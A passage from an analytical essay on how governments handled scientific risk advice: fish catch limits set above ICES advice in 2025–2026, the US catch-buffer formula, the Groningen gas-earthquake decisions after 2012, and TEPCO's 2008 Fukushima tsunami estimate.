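Official accounts of the 2026 catch limits differ widely. Angela Eagle, the British fisheries minister, told parliament in *Conclusion of annual negotiations for 2026 fishing opportunities* (2025) that the deal with the EU set limits for 18 stocks above ICES's headline advice, including limits meant only for bycatch. The European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree on fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025) reported that 81% of limits in the Atlantic and the straits between Denmark and Sweden were in line with MSY advice. But Gilmour and Bell (2026) scored 79 limits for the British government in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, and only 31 (39%) passed.

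The Commission's percentage covers only stocks that the EU manages alone, not the more than 100 limits it negotiates with its neighbours. The British test is strict, so not all of its 46 failures are limits set above the scientific advice. A limit that matches the advice can still fail, for instance because boats have repeatedly caught more than ICES advised or because countries have not agreed how to share the total. Two limits for sole failed because a new clause lets boats take about 36 tonnes of one stock's quota from the neighbouring stock.

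The same test has given a comparable score every year since 2020. The number of limits that passed rose from 27 in 2020 to 36 in 2024 and 2025, then fell to 31. Fewer than half of the limits passed in each of these years.

Gilmour and Bell also found that negotiators had followed 47% of MSY advice but only 15% of precautionary advice (3 of 20 limits). Precautionary advice covers the stocks that scientists know least about, so ministers followed scientific advice least often where the risk was hardest to quantify. Part of the gap may instead exist because boats often catch data-poor species by accident and struggle to avoid them.

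The 2026 catch limit for pollack west of Britain matches the scientific advice only on paper. ICES advised that commercial boats and anglers together should take no more than 3,310 tonnes. Negotiators gave the boats 2,317 tonnes, which left 993 for anglers, who had recently been catching about 1,559 tonnes a year. The total stays within the advice only if anglers catch 36% less than that. The governments were bringing in new controls on anglers but had no evidence of how much these would reduce the catch, so this is an example of the hopeful reinterpretation of evidence described earlier.

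In October 2026, 29 marine scientists wrote to Eagle asking her to follow the scientific advice. They considered more than a quarter of 105 stocks in British waters overfished and reported that cod in the Celtic Sea, south of Ireland, had fallen by 99% in little more than a decade (Strong, 2026, *Scientists press UK on fishing quotas*). Such figures make it hard to argue that the advice has been too cautious, but they can't show how much of the damage came from high limits, because stocks also shrink when the sea warms or when boats exceed their quotas.

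### North Sea cod

Cod in the North Sea and neighbouring waters belong to three sub-stocks that mix and are caught together. ICES advised catching no more than 15,511 tonnes in 2025, according to the agreement published by the UK Government. Britain, the EU and Norway allowed 25,028 tonnes, 61% more.

For 2026 ICES advised catching no cod, mainly to protect the depleted southern sub-stock. It also gave a less cautious option of 12,280 tonnes, with no catch from the southern fish. Fish Focus reported that this option made the southern sub-stock more likely to stay below its safe level, because the sub-stocks mix. The EU, Norway and the UK chose 14,034 tonnes, which is 14% above the less cautious option. The tonnage comes from the Scottish Government's record of the talks, *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom*.

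The negotiators wrote that their figure followed ICES's scenarios for fishing the two northern sub-stocks at the MSY rate. The extra 1,754 tonnes probably come from using the full rate, without the reduction that ICES applies when a stock is below its trigger level. The trade publication World Fishing then reported, in *EU, Norway and UK agree on North Sea fishing opportunities for 2026*, that all North Sea limits for 2026 were in line with MSY, which gives readers no sign that the headline advice for cod was zero.

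Ministers had some grounds for defending the new limit, which was 44% lower than the old one. Eagle told parliament that ICES expected the stock to grow under it. The parties also closed more spawning grounds and restricted cod fishing in the southern North Sea. But Eagle also said that the limit reflected the "social and economic importance" of cod, so the decision counts as an override by the definition used here.

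The chair of the Shetland Fishermen's Association called the zero-catch advice "fleet-ending madness" and described boats as "surrounded by cod", according to Fry Magazine's *ICES recommends zero catch for North Sea cod in 2026*. Full nets are weak evidence of a healthy stock, as the Newfoundland trawlers showed, but the complaint had some basis around Shetland because the advice was largely meant to protect cod further south. The association also proposed larger spawning closures and a voluntary 30% cut in the limits for haddock and whiting, which boats catch along with cod. These measures might well save more cod than a lower cod limit, if boats would respond to that limit by throwing the surplus overboard.

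### The bycatch defence

Since 2019 EU boats have had to land nearly everything they catch from stocks with a limit, and count it against their quotas. If the limit for cod is zero, a boat fishing for Norway lobster has to stop as soon as it catches any cod, which fishermen then call a "choke species". The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation fixing for 2026, 2027 and 2028* (2025) uses this argument to justify bycatch limits above zero where the scientific advice is zero or very low. It also requires "specific, reliable and verifiable evidence" that fisheries would otherwise close early.

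The argument justifies a limit only as large as the bycatch that boats cannot avoid. The limit for Norway pout, a small North Sea fish, seems to meet that standard. ICES advised no catch for the year starting in November 2025, and Britain and the EU allowed 400 tonnes, roughly what boats had recently been catching by accident, according to an EU document published by the Austrian Parliament.

For 2025, scientists advised a catch of zero for cod in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, but ministers allowed 72 tonnes, according to the environmental group FishSec. Nobody fishes for these cod deliberately, and most are caught in nets set for Norway lobster. The whole catch in 2021 was 50 tonnes, according to ICES's *EU standing request on catch scenarios for zero-TAC stocks*. Unless bycatch has risen since, a limit of 72 tonnes gives boats no reason to avoid cod.

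A limit of zero might not have helped the cod much either. ICES links the number of cod killed to the amount of lobster fishing, and thought the stock probably didn't need a separate limit. Restricting lobster fishing or requiring nets that let cod escape would protect the cod better. Ministers took a small step towards this for 2026 by keeping the limit for Norway lobster in the area at its 2025 level, partly to protect the cod. The defence is correct that a strict cod limit would hurt a healthy fishery, but ministers are still responsible for finding another way to reduce cod deaths.

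In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting Baltic bycatch limits, which it judged too generous, by 88% for western cod, 51% for eastern cod and 45% for western herring. Ministers refused all three cuts and kept the limits for 2027 at 266, 430 and 788 tonnes, according to UA.News' *EU keeps Baltic cod and western herring bycatch limits unchanged*. The proposal would have left 32 tonnes for western cod, for which ICES had advised zero. ICES has also advised zero for eastern cod every year since 2019. The Council of the European Union had kept the 2026 limits because it said many fisheries, especially small coastal ones, would otherwise have to stop.

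The defence also depends on boats obeying the duty to land their catch. On 3 December 2026 Costas Kadis, the EU fisheries commissioner, discussed measures to improve that duty, which has not produced the expected results, according to Cyprus Mail's *Kadis outlines EU fisheries reforms, pledges tangible results by 2028* (2026). ICES estimated that discards and undersized landings made up 18% of the North Sea cod catch in 2024. If crews throw unwanted cod back, a zero limit is less likely to close a fishery than ministers fear, but more of the cod killed may go unrecorded. The negotiators gave unreported discarding as one reason for the high cod limit of 2025.

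The defence doesn't cover some limits and fisheries. Boats fish for eels on purpose, for example, and in November 2025 ICES again advised against catching any. EU rules ban sea fishing for eel for six months of the year, with exceptions, and allow it for the other six.

Sole in the Kattegat and neighbouring waters is also a target stock. By law, catch limits for such stocks must keep the chance of falling below the limit biomass under 5%. For 2025 the Commission proposed allowing bycatch only, but ministers set a catch limit of 209 tonnes, which left a 14% chance, according to FishSec. A year later ICES estimated that the stock would be below the limit biomass in 2026. The decision was wrong regardless of that estimate, because the risk was nearly three times the legal maximum.

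Environmental groups have gone to court over limits set above scientific advice. The EU had promised to end overfishing of all stocks by 2020, yet in that year ministers set limits above zero for four stocks of cod, whiting and plaice for which scientists had advised no catch. In June 2023 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's highest court, compared an unenforced deadline to a promise of "no more chocolate from Monday" in which Monday never comes. She proposed striking the limits down (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-330/22*, 2023).

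The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Friends of the Irish Environment* (2024), finding nothing that made the limits invalid. In *EU’s top court falls short of applying clear overfishing rules* (2024), ClientEarth, the legal charity that supported the case, interprets the ruling to mean that ministers may not approve overfishing of target stocks but keep some discretion over bycatch. The industry association Europêche (2024) welcomed the recognition that fisheries management must also consider companies and workers. Celtic Sea cod, which has since been reported down by 99%, was one of the four stocks. Much of that fall may have come before 2020, but scientists had advised a zero catch because the stock was in poor condition.

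### Mackerel and the problem of shares

Mackerel catch limits exceed scientific advice because the countries that fish the stock cannot agree on who should cut. ICES advised a 70% reduction for 2026, to about 174,000 tonnes. On 16 December 2025 Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes and allocated themselves 79.45% of it, according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*. Their share was about 237,600 tonnes, 36% more than ICES had advised for all countries combined.

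The EU was not part of the deal. According to WeAreAquaculture's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits*, it had set a provisional limit for the first half of the year based on 90% of the advised catch, and the cut affected Ireland especially badly. Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes. This brought the combined quotas of the four partners and Russia to about 305,000 tonnes, 75% above the advice, excluding any quotas for the EU or Greenland.

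A country that is alone in cutting its mackerel quota bears the full loss of income, while its neighbours can catch many of the fish it leaves. It may also weaken its claim to a share of future catches. EU boat owners complained that the four-party deal rewarded countries that had set inflated quotas in earlier years, and wanted trade measures against them.

In the summer of 2026, members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which manages fishing in international waters, capped Russia's mackerel catch there at 1,495 tonnes and barred support for boats that exceeded the cap. These measures took effect on 28 August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Several of the countries behind the cap had themselves agreed to a total catch that exceeded scientific advice by about 125,000 tonnes, nearly twice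 Russia's whole quota.

Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* reported that the advice for 2027 then doubled to 352,938 tonnes because the spawning stock had recovered above its critical threshold. The previous year's 299,010 tonnes now looks modest, but nobody negotiating in December 2025 could have known what the new advice would be.

Such swings give fishing companies a reasonable argument for gradual change, since a fleet that loses 70% of its catch may go bankrupt before the recovery. European negotiators sometimes limit how far a quota can move in a year, as Baird Maritime's *Scotland secures £540m in 2026 fishing opportunities following negotiations with coastal states* explains. But a cap on cuts keeps catches high when a stock is shrinking.

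In November 2026 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission set the 2027 total catch limit for mackerel at the level scientists advised, with Russia voting against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. In the past, countries agreed on a total and then announced national quotas that added up to more. The Marine Stewardship Council, a certification body, estimates that catches of mackerel, blue whiting and Norwegian herring exceeded the advised levels by a total of about 7.5 million tonnes over the past decade, Fishnews also reported. All the fisheries for these three stocks have lost the council's sustainability label.

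EU ministers are due to settle the remaining Atlantic limits for 2027 on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*.

### The American rule

In the United States, eight regional councils propose the catch limits for federal waters. Their members include fishermen and state officials, and each council has a committee of scientists. In 2006 Congress revised the main fisheries law, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, so that a council's annual limit may not exceed the level its scientists recommend, even to save jobs. A council can set a lower limit to allow for problems such as poor control over what boats catch.

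The scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, the catch at which boats would be fishing the stock at the highest sustainable rate. They then subtract a buffer for scientific uncertainty to get the acceptable biological catch. The council sets its annual limit at or below that. Under federal guidelines, the acceptable biological catch may not have more than a 50% chance of causing overfishing.

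Several councils calculate the buffer with a formula:

acceptable catch = median overfishing limit × exp(σ × z)

Here σ is the uncertainty of the estimate on a logarithmic scale, and z depends on the chance of overfishing that the council accepts. For a 40% chance, z is −0.253, the point on a standard normal curve with 40% of the area to its left. Suppose the median overfishing limit is 10,000 tonnes and σ is 0.36, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true limit is between 7,000 and 14,300 tonnes. The acceptable catch is then 10,000 × exp(0.36 × −0.253), or about 9,130 tonnes. Doubling σ to 0.72 lowers the catch to about 8,330 tonnes.

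| Accepted chance of overfishing | σ = 0.36 | σ = 0.72 | σ = 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 45% | 9,560 | 9,130 | 8,340 |
| 40% | 9,130 | 8,330 | 6,940 |
| 20% | 7,390 | 5,460 | 2,980 |

*Acceptable catch in tonnes*

The council normally chooses the accepted chance of overfishing, and the scientists choose σ. This division is sensible because how much risk to take is a political question, while how uncertain an estimate is is a scientific one. It also allows the bargaining to happen earlier. An American council can set its tolerance for risk as a general policy before anyone knows how it will affect a particular port, whereas European ministers argue about exceeding the recommended catch after they have seen it.

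But lowering σ allows a larger catch, just as accepting more risk does. A council that accepts a 45% risk with σ at 0.72 gets the same 9,130 tonnes as one that accepts 40% with σ at 0.36. Anyone who wants a larger catch can therefore press for a lower σ without asking for more risk.

σ is partly a convention. Scientists advising the council for the Pacific coast derived 0.36 by measuring how much estimates changed between successive assessments of the same stocks. Those changes can be much smaller than the estimates' actual errors. If every assessment makes the same wrong assumption about natural deaths, the estimates will agree and all be wrong. For stocks with poorer data, the scientists simply doubled the figure to 0.72, or doubled it again to 1.44. They later raised the basic value to 0.5, which in this example would cut the catch to about 8,810 tonnes with no new information about the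 fish.

The buffer is also small compared with the errors that assessments sometimes contain. In 1986, the northern cod stock was about 60% of the estimate. A similar error here would put the true overfishing limit at 6,000 tonnes, and boats taking 9,130 tonnes would exceed it by about half.

The US rule hurts fishing towns economically when scientists sharply lower their estimate of a fish stock. In 2013, for instance, managers cut the limit for cod in the Gulf of Maine by more than three-quarters, a heavy loss for the small ports of New England. A European minister could have softened such a cut by exceeding the scientific advice, but the American council could lawfully set a higher limit only by getting its scientists to recommend one.

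Critics therefore complain that the law moves the pressure onto the scientists. When the scientists' number is binding, companies and politicians have a reason to dispute the model, the survey or the choice of years. In the formula, raising the overfishing limit by 10% raises the catch by 10%, about as much as halving σ from 0.72 to 0.36. If scientists give way, they soften the advice itself, and outsiders can't detect this by comparing the limit with the advice. In Europe, the difference between the advice and the limits ministers set is on record, which is how Gilmour and Bell could score the ministers. Outside review and published models make it harder for scientists to give way unnoticed, but they also slow each assessment.

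Overfishing has become less common in US waters since the rule took effect, though not only because of the rule. In 1996 Congress had already required managers to rebuild depleted stocks, and that requirement stayed in force. Livelihoods still affect how much managers allow boats to catch, because the law requires them to consider the needs of fishing communities when they plan how fast to rebuild a stock. Stocks managed under international agreements are exempt from the annual limits, so a law like this would not by itself have settled a dispute like the one over mackerel.

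## The Groningen gas field after the 2012 Huizinge earthquake

In January 2013 the Dutch mining regulator, State Supervision of Mines, advised the government to cut production from the Groningen gas field as far and as fast as realistically possible. It feared that stronger earthquakes could kill people. The minister commissioned studies first, and the field produced more gas that year than in the years before.

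NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, had been extracting the gas since 1963 from beneath a region of farms, villages and small towns. The state took most of the profit, about €363 billion over sixty years according to *Groningers before Gas*, the 2023 report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was a partner in the business and was also responsible for energy policy and residents' safety.

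### How gas extraction causes earthquakes

The gas sits in the pores of a sandstone layer about three kilometres down, where its pressure helps carry the weight of the rock above. As wells remove the gas, the pressure falls and the weight squeezes the sandstone thinner. Faults cut through the layer, and the rock on one side of a fault may compact more than on the other. Stress then builds along the fault until it slips.

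The sandstone compacted slowly at first, and instruments recorded no earthquake in the field until 1991. The earthquakes since then have been low in magnitude but shallow, and Groningen's soft clay and peat can amplify the shaking. The peak shaking in a magnitude 3.4 earthquake there in 2018 was as strong as in a deeper magnitude 5.8 earthquake at Roermond, in the south of the country, in 1992.

NAM denied for years that its wells caused earthquakes, and accepted the link only after an official study in 1993. That study estimated the strongest possible earthquake at magnitude 3.3. The national weather and earthquake institute, KNMI, raised the figure to 3.8 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2004. KNMI's 2004 calculation gave a 16% chance that the true maximum was higher, but NAM's director told the inquiry that he had read 3.9 as "a solid upper limit".

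### Why the regulator gave up the upper limit

On 16 August 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6, the strongest so far, struck near the village of Huizinge and led to more than 2,000 damage claims. Muntendam-Bos and de Waal (2013), two of the regulator's staff, then analysed the Groningen earthquakes separately in *Reassessment of the probability of higher magnitude earthquakes*, whereas KNMI had pooled them with earthquakes from other Dutch gas fields.

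They found that earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more had increased from about four a year in the 1990s to 28 in 2011. Yearly production had risen from about 20 billion cubic metres (bcm) in 2000 to about 50. The mix of sizes had stayed the same, with each step of one magnitude making earthquakes ten times rarer. If there is no upper limit, the expected number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M is therefore

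N(M) = N(1.5) × 10^−(M − 1.5).

An upper limit on magnitude would cause a shortage of large earthquakes, but Groningen had had too few earthquakes of any size for such a shortage to be detectable. Instruments had recorded about 200 of magnitude 1.5 or more. With no upper limit, the formula predicts 200 × 10^−2.4, or about 0.8, earthquakes of magnitude 3.9 or more, so there was a 45% chance that none would have happened yet. Muntendam-Bos and de Waal ran 100,000 simulations and concluded that the maximum could be anything above 3.6. They thought that a limit probably existed, but that finding it would take other evidence, such as the size of the faults.

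They expected about 20 earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more in the next twelve months. The chance that at least one would reach 3.9 was zero if the true maximum magnitude was 3.9, 5.8% if it was 4.5 and 7.6% if it was 6.0. The chance of one reaching 4.5 was between zero and 2%. They also calculated how the danger would change with production. The figures below assume a maximum of 5.0 and cover the four years to mid-2016.

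| Yearly production (bcm) | Expected earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more | Chance of one above 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93 | 6.1% |
| 40 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 30 | 65 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 45 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.4% |

At about 12 bcm a year, the earthquakes might almost stop after some years.

KNMI agreed that earthquakes were increasing and that the data could not establish an upper limit on their magnitude. But it called the model linking them to production speculative, and the two analysts themselves advised caution in using it. NAM had a simpler model, with 0.32 earthquakes for every billion cubic metres of gas extracted. Both models implied that halving production would roughly halve the number of earthquakes the next year. In NAM's model, however, slower production only spreads the same earthquakes over more years, unless some gas stays in the ground for good. Even so, a cut would have given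 people time to strengthen their houses.

The risk was unquantified despite all these percentages, because they depended on an unknown maximum and a disputed model.

### The minister's reply

Muntendam-Bos and de Waal wrote that their results could justify precautionary measures while research went on. Henk Kamp, who had been minister of economic affairs for about two months, decided to have the research done first and did not limit production in the meantime.

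The decision deferred any tighter limit on production while researchers studied the problem. Kamp was due to decide on production in January 2014, and until then the only restriction was an older ten-year cap averaging 42.5 bcm a year. GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, treated that cap as a sales target. It paid bonuses for getting close to the cap, encouraged power plants to switch to Groningen gas and had long-running export contracts.

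After a cold spring, GasTerra told the ministry in May 2013 that production would be unusually high and that the company could still influence the total. Officials replied in June that it could go ahead. The field produced 54 billion cubic metres that year. GasTerra's supervisory board, which included a government representative, gave the year's sales performance ten out of ten.

In November 2012 GasTerra told Kamp's officials that gas from elsewhere could replace 20 bcm a year, so that 27 bcm from Groningen would be enough. The inquiry found that they never passed this figure on to him, though a memo did warn him that a cut in midwinter might cause panic on the gas market. Kamp therefore knew about the earthquake risk but not that other gas could make up for a large cut in production. A geologist at the ministry had already argued in September that uncertainty was no reason to wait and that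 more research would only be "buying time".

Kamp later told the inquiry that the missing information would not have changed his decision. If so, his officials' silence matters less, and he is more responsible for the result.

### What the studies could have changed

Research might have found the maximum magnitude, shown whether slower production prevented earthquakes or only postponed them, and identified the weakest houses. House strength greatly affected residents' risk. Since 2015 the Dutch safety standard has capped each resident's yearly risk of dying in an earthquake at one in 100,000. The regulator's model gave a 1.6% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 4.5 in the year from July 2013, assuming production of 50 bcm and a maximum magnitude of 5.0. That alone would breach the standard for anyone with more than about a one in 1,600 chance of dying in such an earthquake. In January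 2013 nobody knew how many people lived in houses weak enough to put them at that risk.

The researchers could have looked for answers while the field produced less than 54 bcm. According to the model, delaying a cut to 30 bcm by a year raised the expected number of earthquakes in that year from 14 to 23, and the chance of one above magnitude 4.5 from 1.0% to 1.6%.

The state's income from all Dutch natural gas was €15.3 billion in 2013, so a large cut in production would have caused a budget shortfall. Much of that income would only have been delayed, because gas left underground can be sold later, but compaction of the rock is permanent. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about irreversible choices therefore favoured cutting production while the research was under way. Shell and ExxonMobil feared that any gas left behind would never be extracted, and most of what remained is still underground.

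Brookings' *Shaken, not stirred* reports that the studies put the maximum magnitude for the next three to five years at 4.1, with a 10% margin of error, and could provide little information about later years. The studies did not restore the old upper limit. The regulator now called for drastic production cuts around Loppersum, the most dangerous area.

Kamp proposed a limit of 40 bcm for 2014. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wanted a higher limit and wrote to him that the reduction was "an enormous loss for the budget". The cabinet settled on 42.5 bcm, overriding the regulator's advice even though the studies had given no reason to think the regulator was wrong. When a mild year reduced demand, Kamp stressed to GasTerra how much the budget needed the planned revenue, and the company looked for extra buyers to reach the limit.

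### Security of supply as a safety matter

The ministry argued that cutting gas production too deeply would also endanger people, since old people might freeze and hospitals might lose their heating. The argument has some force because boilers in the Netherlands and parts of Germany, Belgium and France were built for Groningen gas, which contains less energy than most other gas. These boilers can use other gas only after a plant has diluted it with nitrogen, and the number of such plants was limited.

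Kamp told the inquiry he had been told that security of supply required at least 30 bcm of Groningen gas a year, or 40 bcm if production had to stay level all year. Level production needs a higher total because the field has to run in summer at the rate that winter demands. Some experts thought that swings in output caused earthquakes, but the regulator had dropped the idea from its January 2013 advice because the evidence was too uncertain. Security of supply was a good reason not to cut production straight to 12 bcm, but it could not justify the 54 bcm produced in 2013, which was well above even the higher minimum.

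The inquiry called the argument a smokescreen. It pointed out that in a shortage the government could have cut off large industrial users before homes and hospitals, although nobody had settled who had the authority to do so. The state also made itself more dependent on Groningen in 2016, when it declined to spend €500 million on another nitrogen plant.

### Cuts and closure

In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board, an independent investigator of accidents and disasters, concluded that the companies and the government had put production ahead of safety. It called them a "closed system", according to Fox Business' *Report says Dutch authorities, energy companies put gas revenues ahead*. The board also criticised the regulator for lacking independence, as DutchNews.nl's *Public safety downplayed for profits in Groningen gas fields* (2015) reports. That criticism seems inconsistent with the regulator's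 January 2013 advice, which went against the wishes of everyone in the gas business.

The courts had more effect. In November 2015 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the government's production decisions and imposed a lower cap on extraction. In 2017 it rejected a plan to allow 21.6 bcm a year for five years because the minister had not assessed the risk. The court held that if the risk could not be assessed, he should at least have investigated another way to take residents' safety into account. After that ruling, a minister could no longer use the lack of a reliable risk estimate to justify continued production.

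In 2017, another court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable. The inquiry calls this order a turning point, after which Shell and ExxonMobil no longer wanted NAM to be liable for the consequences and drew up plans to end production. A court of appeal later found no grounds to prosecute, according to OOG TV's *NAM maakte vorig jaar 400 miljoen winst* (2026).

After a magnitude 3.4 earthquake at Zeerijp in January 2018, the regulator, State Supervision of Mines, advised capping production at 12 bcm. It acknowledged large uncertainties and chose "to be on the conservative side" (*Gas production needs to be reduced significantly*, 2018). The new minister, Eric Wiebes, said he would follow the advice as quickly as possible, and soon decided to end production altogether.

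| Year | Groningen gas (bcm) | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 20 | production |
| 2011 | about 50 | production |
| 2013 | 54 | production |
| 2014 | 42.5 | limit |
| 2017 | 21.6 | limit, rejected by the court |
| 2018 | 12 | regulator's advice and minister's goal |
| 2023 | – | production stops |

The regulator's analysts had already linked production of 12 bcm with minimal risk in January 2013. Over the next five years, the evidence grew and the courts intervened, but following the advice also became much cheaper. The state's gas income had fallen to €3.2 billion by 2017, and the economy had recovered.

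### Damage without mass deaths

By the end of 2022, people had reported damage more than 267,000 times. More than 27,000 buildings needed strengthening so that the people inside could get out in a heavy earthquake, but builders had finished strengthening only about 30% of them. Residents waited years for decisions about their homes. Researchers found that people whose homes were damaged repeatedly developed stress-related health complaints, which could lead to premature death.

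No earthquake in Groningen has caused mass deaths, and none since 2012 has been stronger than the one at Huizinge. In 2018, Jan de Jong, who led the regulator in 2013, still called the government's decision ruthless because "people could have died", according to NL Times' *Dutch told to slash gas extraction by half to stop earthquakes* (2018).

By the regulator's own figures, a good outcome was likely. With production at 50 bcm a year and a maximum possible magnitude of 5.0, there was a 94% chance of getting through four years without an earthquake above 4.5. Several quiet years would also be weak evidence about the maximum. If maximums of 3.9 and 5.0 had seemed equally plausible at first, four years at that rate of production without an earthquake of 3.9 or more would still leave a 42% chance that the maximum was 5.0. The actual evidence was weaker still, because the government began cutting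 production in 2014. The lack of deaths therefore does not show that the warning was mistaken or that taking the risk was reasonable.

The inquiry judged Kamp ten years later, when it knew the scale of the damage and that no production cut had caused a serious shortage. Such hindsight can be unfair to him, but the inquiry's main criticism relies on what the ministry knew in January 2013, when it had both the regulator's warning and GasTerra's figure of 27 bcm. It was reasonable to commission the studies but not to let production rise while the researchers worked.

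### Pressure to reopen the field

In 2024 the Netherlands decided to close the field permanently and fill its wells with cement. In 2026 war in Iran pushed up gas prices. By June, Dutch gas stores were 19% full, compared with 50% a year earlier (Darroch, 2026, *Gasunie warns winter gas reserves need to be refilled faster*).

The right-wing party JA21 proposed a law in March to keep some wells open as an emergency reserve. Hart van Nederland reports in *JA21 wil met initiatiefwet Groninger gasputten als noodvoorraad behouden* that about a quarter of the 337 wells had been sealed and that the plan seemed to lack a majority in parliament. The research institute TNO also advised against sealing the rest (Stamm, *Wird in Groningen trotz Erdbeben bald wieder Gas gefördert?*). Garicano (2026) argues in *The Dutch are filling gas wells with cement* that destroying idle wells does not improve safety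 and only prevents a later government from changing its mind.

The value of keeping options open now favours the people who want the gas, because wells can be sealed later but are hard to replace once sealed. But their proposal carries risk. It would allow some extraction just to keep the equipment working, as Westerwolde Actueel's *Initiatiefwet JA21 zet basis onder herstel van Groningen en Noord-Drenthe onder druk* (2026) explains, and the programme for strengthening houses assumes that extraction has ended. Another magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck Zeerijp in November 2025, and NAM says a stronger one remains possible.

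In October 2026 the regional authorities asked JA21 not to submit the bill. They argued that residents had been promised a permanent closure after decades in which national energy interests came first. Residents have good reason to doubt that a government would use the wells only in an emergency, because in 2013 the ministry cited security of supply while the field produced twice as much gas as GasTerra had said was necessary.

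## The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO's managers asked an engineering society to study the question and kept the reactors running in the meantime, much as the Dutch government later did with the gas wells at Groningen. The society had not finished when a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down.

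### Where the estimate came from

In the 1960s, the plant's designers planned for waves of up to 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami from the 1960 Chile earthquake. They put the seawater pumps that cooled the reactors on ground at 4 metres, and the reactor and turbine buildings on ground at 10 metres. A wave above 4 metres would stop the seawater cooling, and one above 10 metres would also disable the batteries and emergency generators.

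In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunami heights, which drew on research by the power companies. It gave an estimate of 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi, later corrected to 6.1, and TEPCO raised the pumps. The method relied on past tsunamis whose heights were reliably recorded, so it could easily miss one that comes every 500 or 1,000 years. Members of the society's committee discussed waves higher than the method would predict but published no warning about them, according to the government's Investigation Committee in *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* (2011).

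In July 2002 scientists at the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published an assessment of the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under northern Japan. They knew of three earthquakes near the trench that had caused great tsunamis, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, none of them off Fukushima. They concluded that the next could strike anywhere along the trench between northern Honshu and the coast east of Tokyo. At a rate of three earthquakes in about 400 years, the chance of another somewhere on that stretch within 30 years is roughly 20%. For a section a quarter as long, such as the part off Fukushima, the chance is about 6%.

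In 2003 the scientists graded their confidence in this forecast C, on a scale from A (highest) to D (lowest), both for where such earthquakes could happen and for how likely they were. In 2006 another government body, the Central Disaster Management Council, excluded earthquakes off Fukushima from its planning because nobody had confirmed that they recurred there.

TEPCO had to take a position on the assessment after September 2006, when the regulator told power companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. In early 2008, an outside expert advised TEPCO's staff to include a great earthquake off Fukushima, since nobody could rule one out. The staff moved a computer model of the 1896 earthquake, which had happened further north, to the trench off Fukushima. The modelled wave was 9.3 metres high near reactor 2, 10.2 metres near reactor 5 and 15.7 metres at the southern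 end of the site.

### The meetings of June and July 2008

Around 10 June 2008, the staff took these figures to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, who managed the company's nuclear equipment and would run the plant during the disaster. Muto asked what it would take to protect the pumps and to build a wall in the sea. Around 31 July, the staff reported that a wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years.

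An earthquake in July 2007 shut all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest plant, and in the year to March 2008 the company made a net loss of about ¥150 billion, its first in 28 years. Muto and Yoshida later told investigators that at the time they were busy trying to restart the plant and thought much more about shaking than about tsunamis.

Muto decided that the 2002 assessment was too unsettled to use as a basis for design. TEPCO would ask the civil engineers' society to study it and would build defences if the society found them necessary. Until then, TEPCO would complete the regulator's check using the society's existing method, which gave a wave of about 6 metres. Muto's superior, Ichiro Takekuro, had heard of the plan by August and did not change it.

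The two managers told investigators that they had not believed such a wave would come because, in their estimate, the staff had simply moved an earthquake to the worst possible place for the plant. They said they had consulted the society only to be on the safe side. Managers also objected that a wall might protect the plant but harm nearby villages. None of these reasons was about money, although the managers heard the price of the wall at the same meeting.

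Others at TEPCO took the estimate more seriously. In a paper for a meeting on 10 September 2008, they wrote that measures against a higher tsunami were "indispensable", according to *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant*. TEPCO replied that it did not have to act on the estimate because experts disagreed about how to predict such earthquakes. CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, maintains in its *News Watch* that the company's executive committee had approved the measures employees wanted before the managers delayed and rejected them.

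The managers deferred action for study, and in some ways they were serious about it. The society was due to answer by October 2012, and the managers had said what they would do if it confirmed the danger. But they ordered no extra protection in the meantime. By TEPCO's own account, it made its request to the society in June 2009, almost eleven months after the July meeting. The answer would have come more than four years after that meeting, and the company could have built the wall by then.

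In December 2008 one of the experts TEPCO consulted told its staff that the company could build defences or ignore the government's assessment, but that it would need positive evidence to ignore it. Layers of sand along the coast might show, for example, that no such tsunami had happened there. This put the burden of proof on TEPCO, whereas Muto's plan required the society to show that the existing safety case was wrong.

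In the winter of 2009–10, TEPCO searched for sand left by past tsunamis. It found deposits from the great Jogan tsunami of 869 about 10 km north of the plant, but none to the south. By then, its staff had used a model of the Jogan earthquake to calculate waves of up to 9.2 metres at the plant. Waves that high would submerge the pumps but not reach the reactor buildings.

### What the regulator knew

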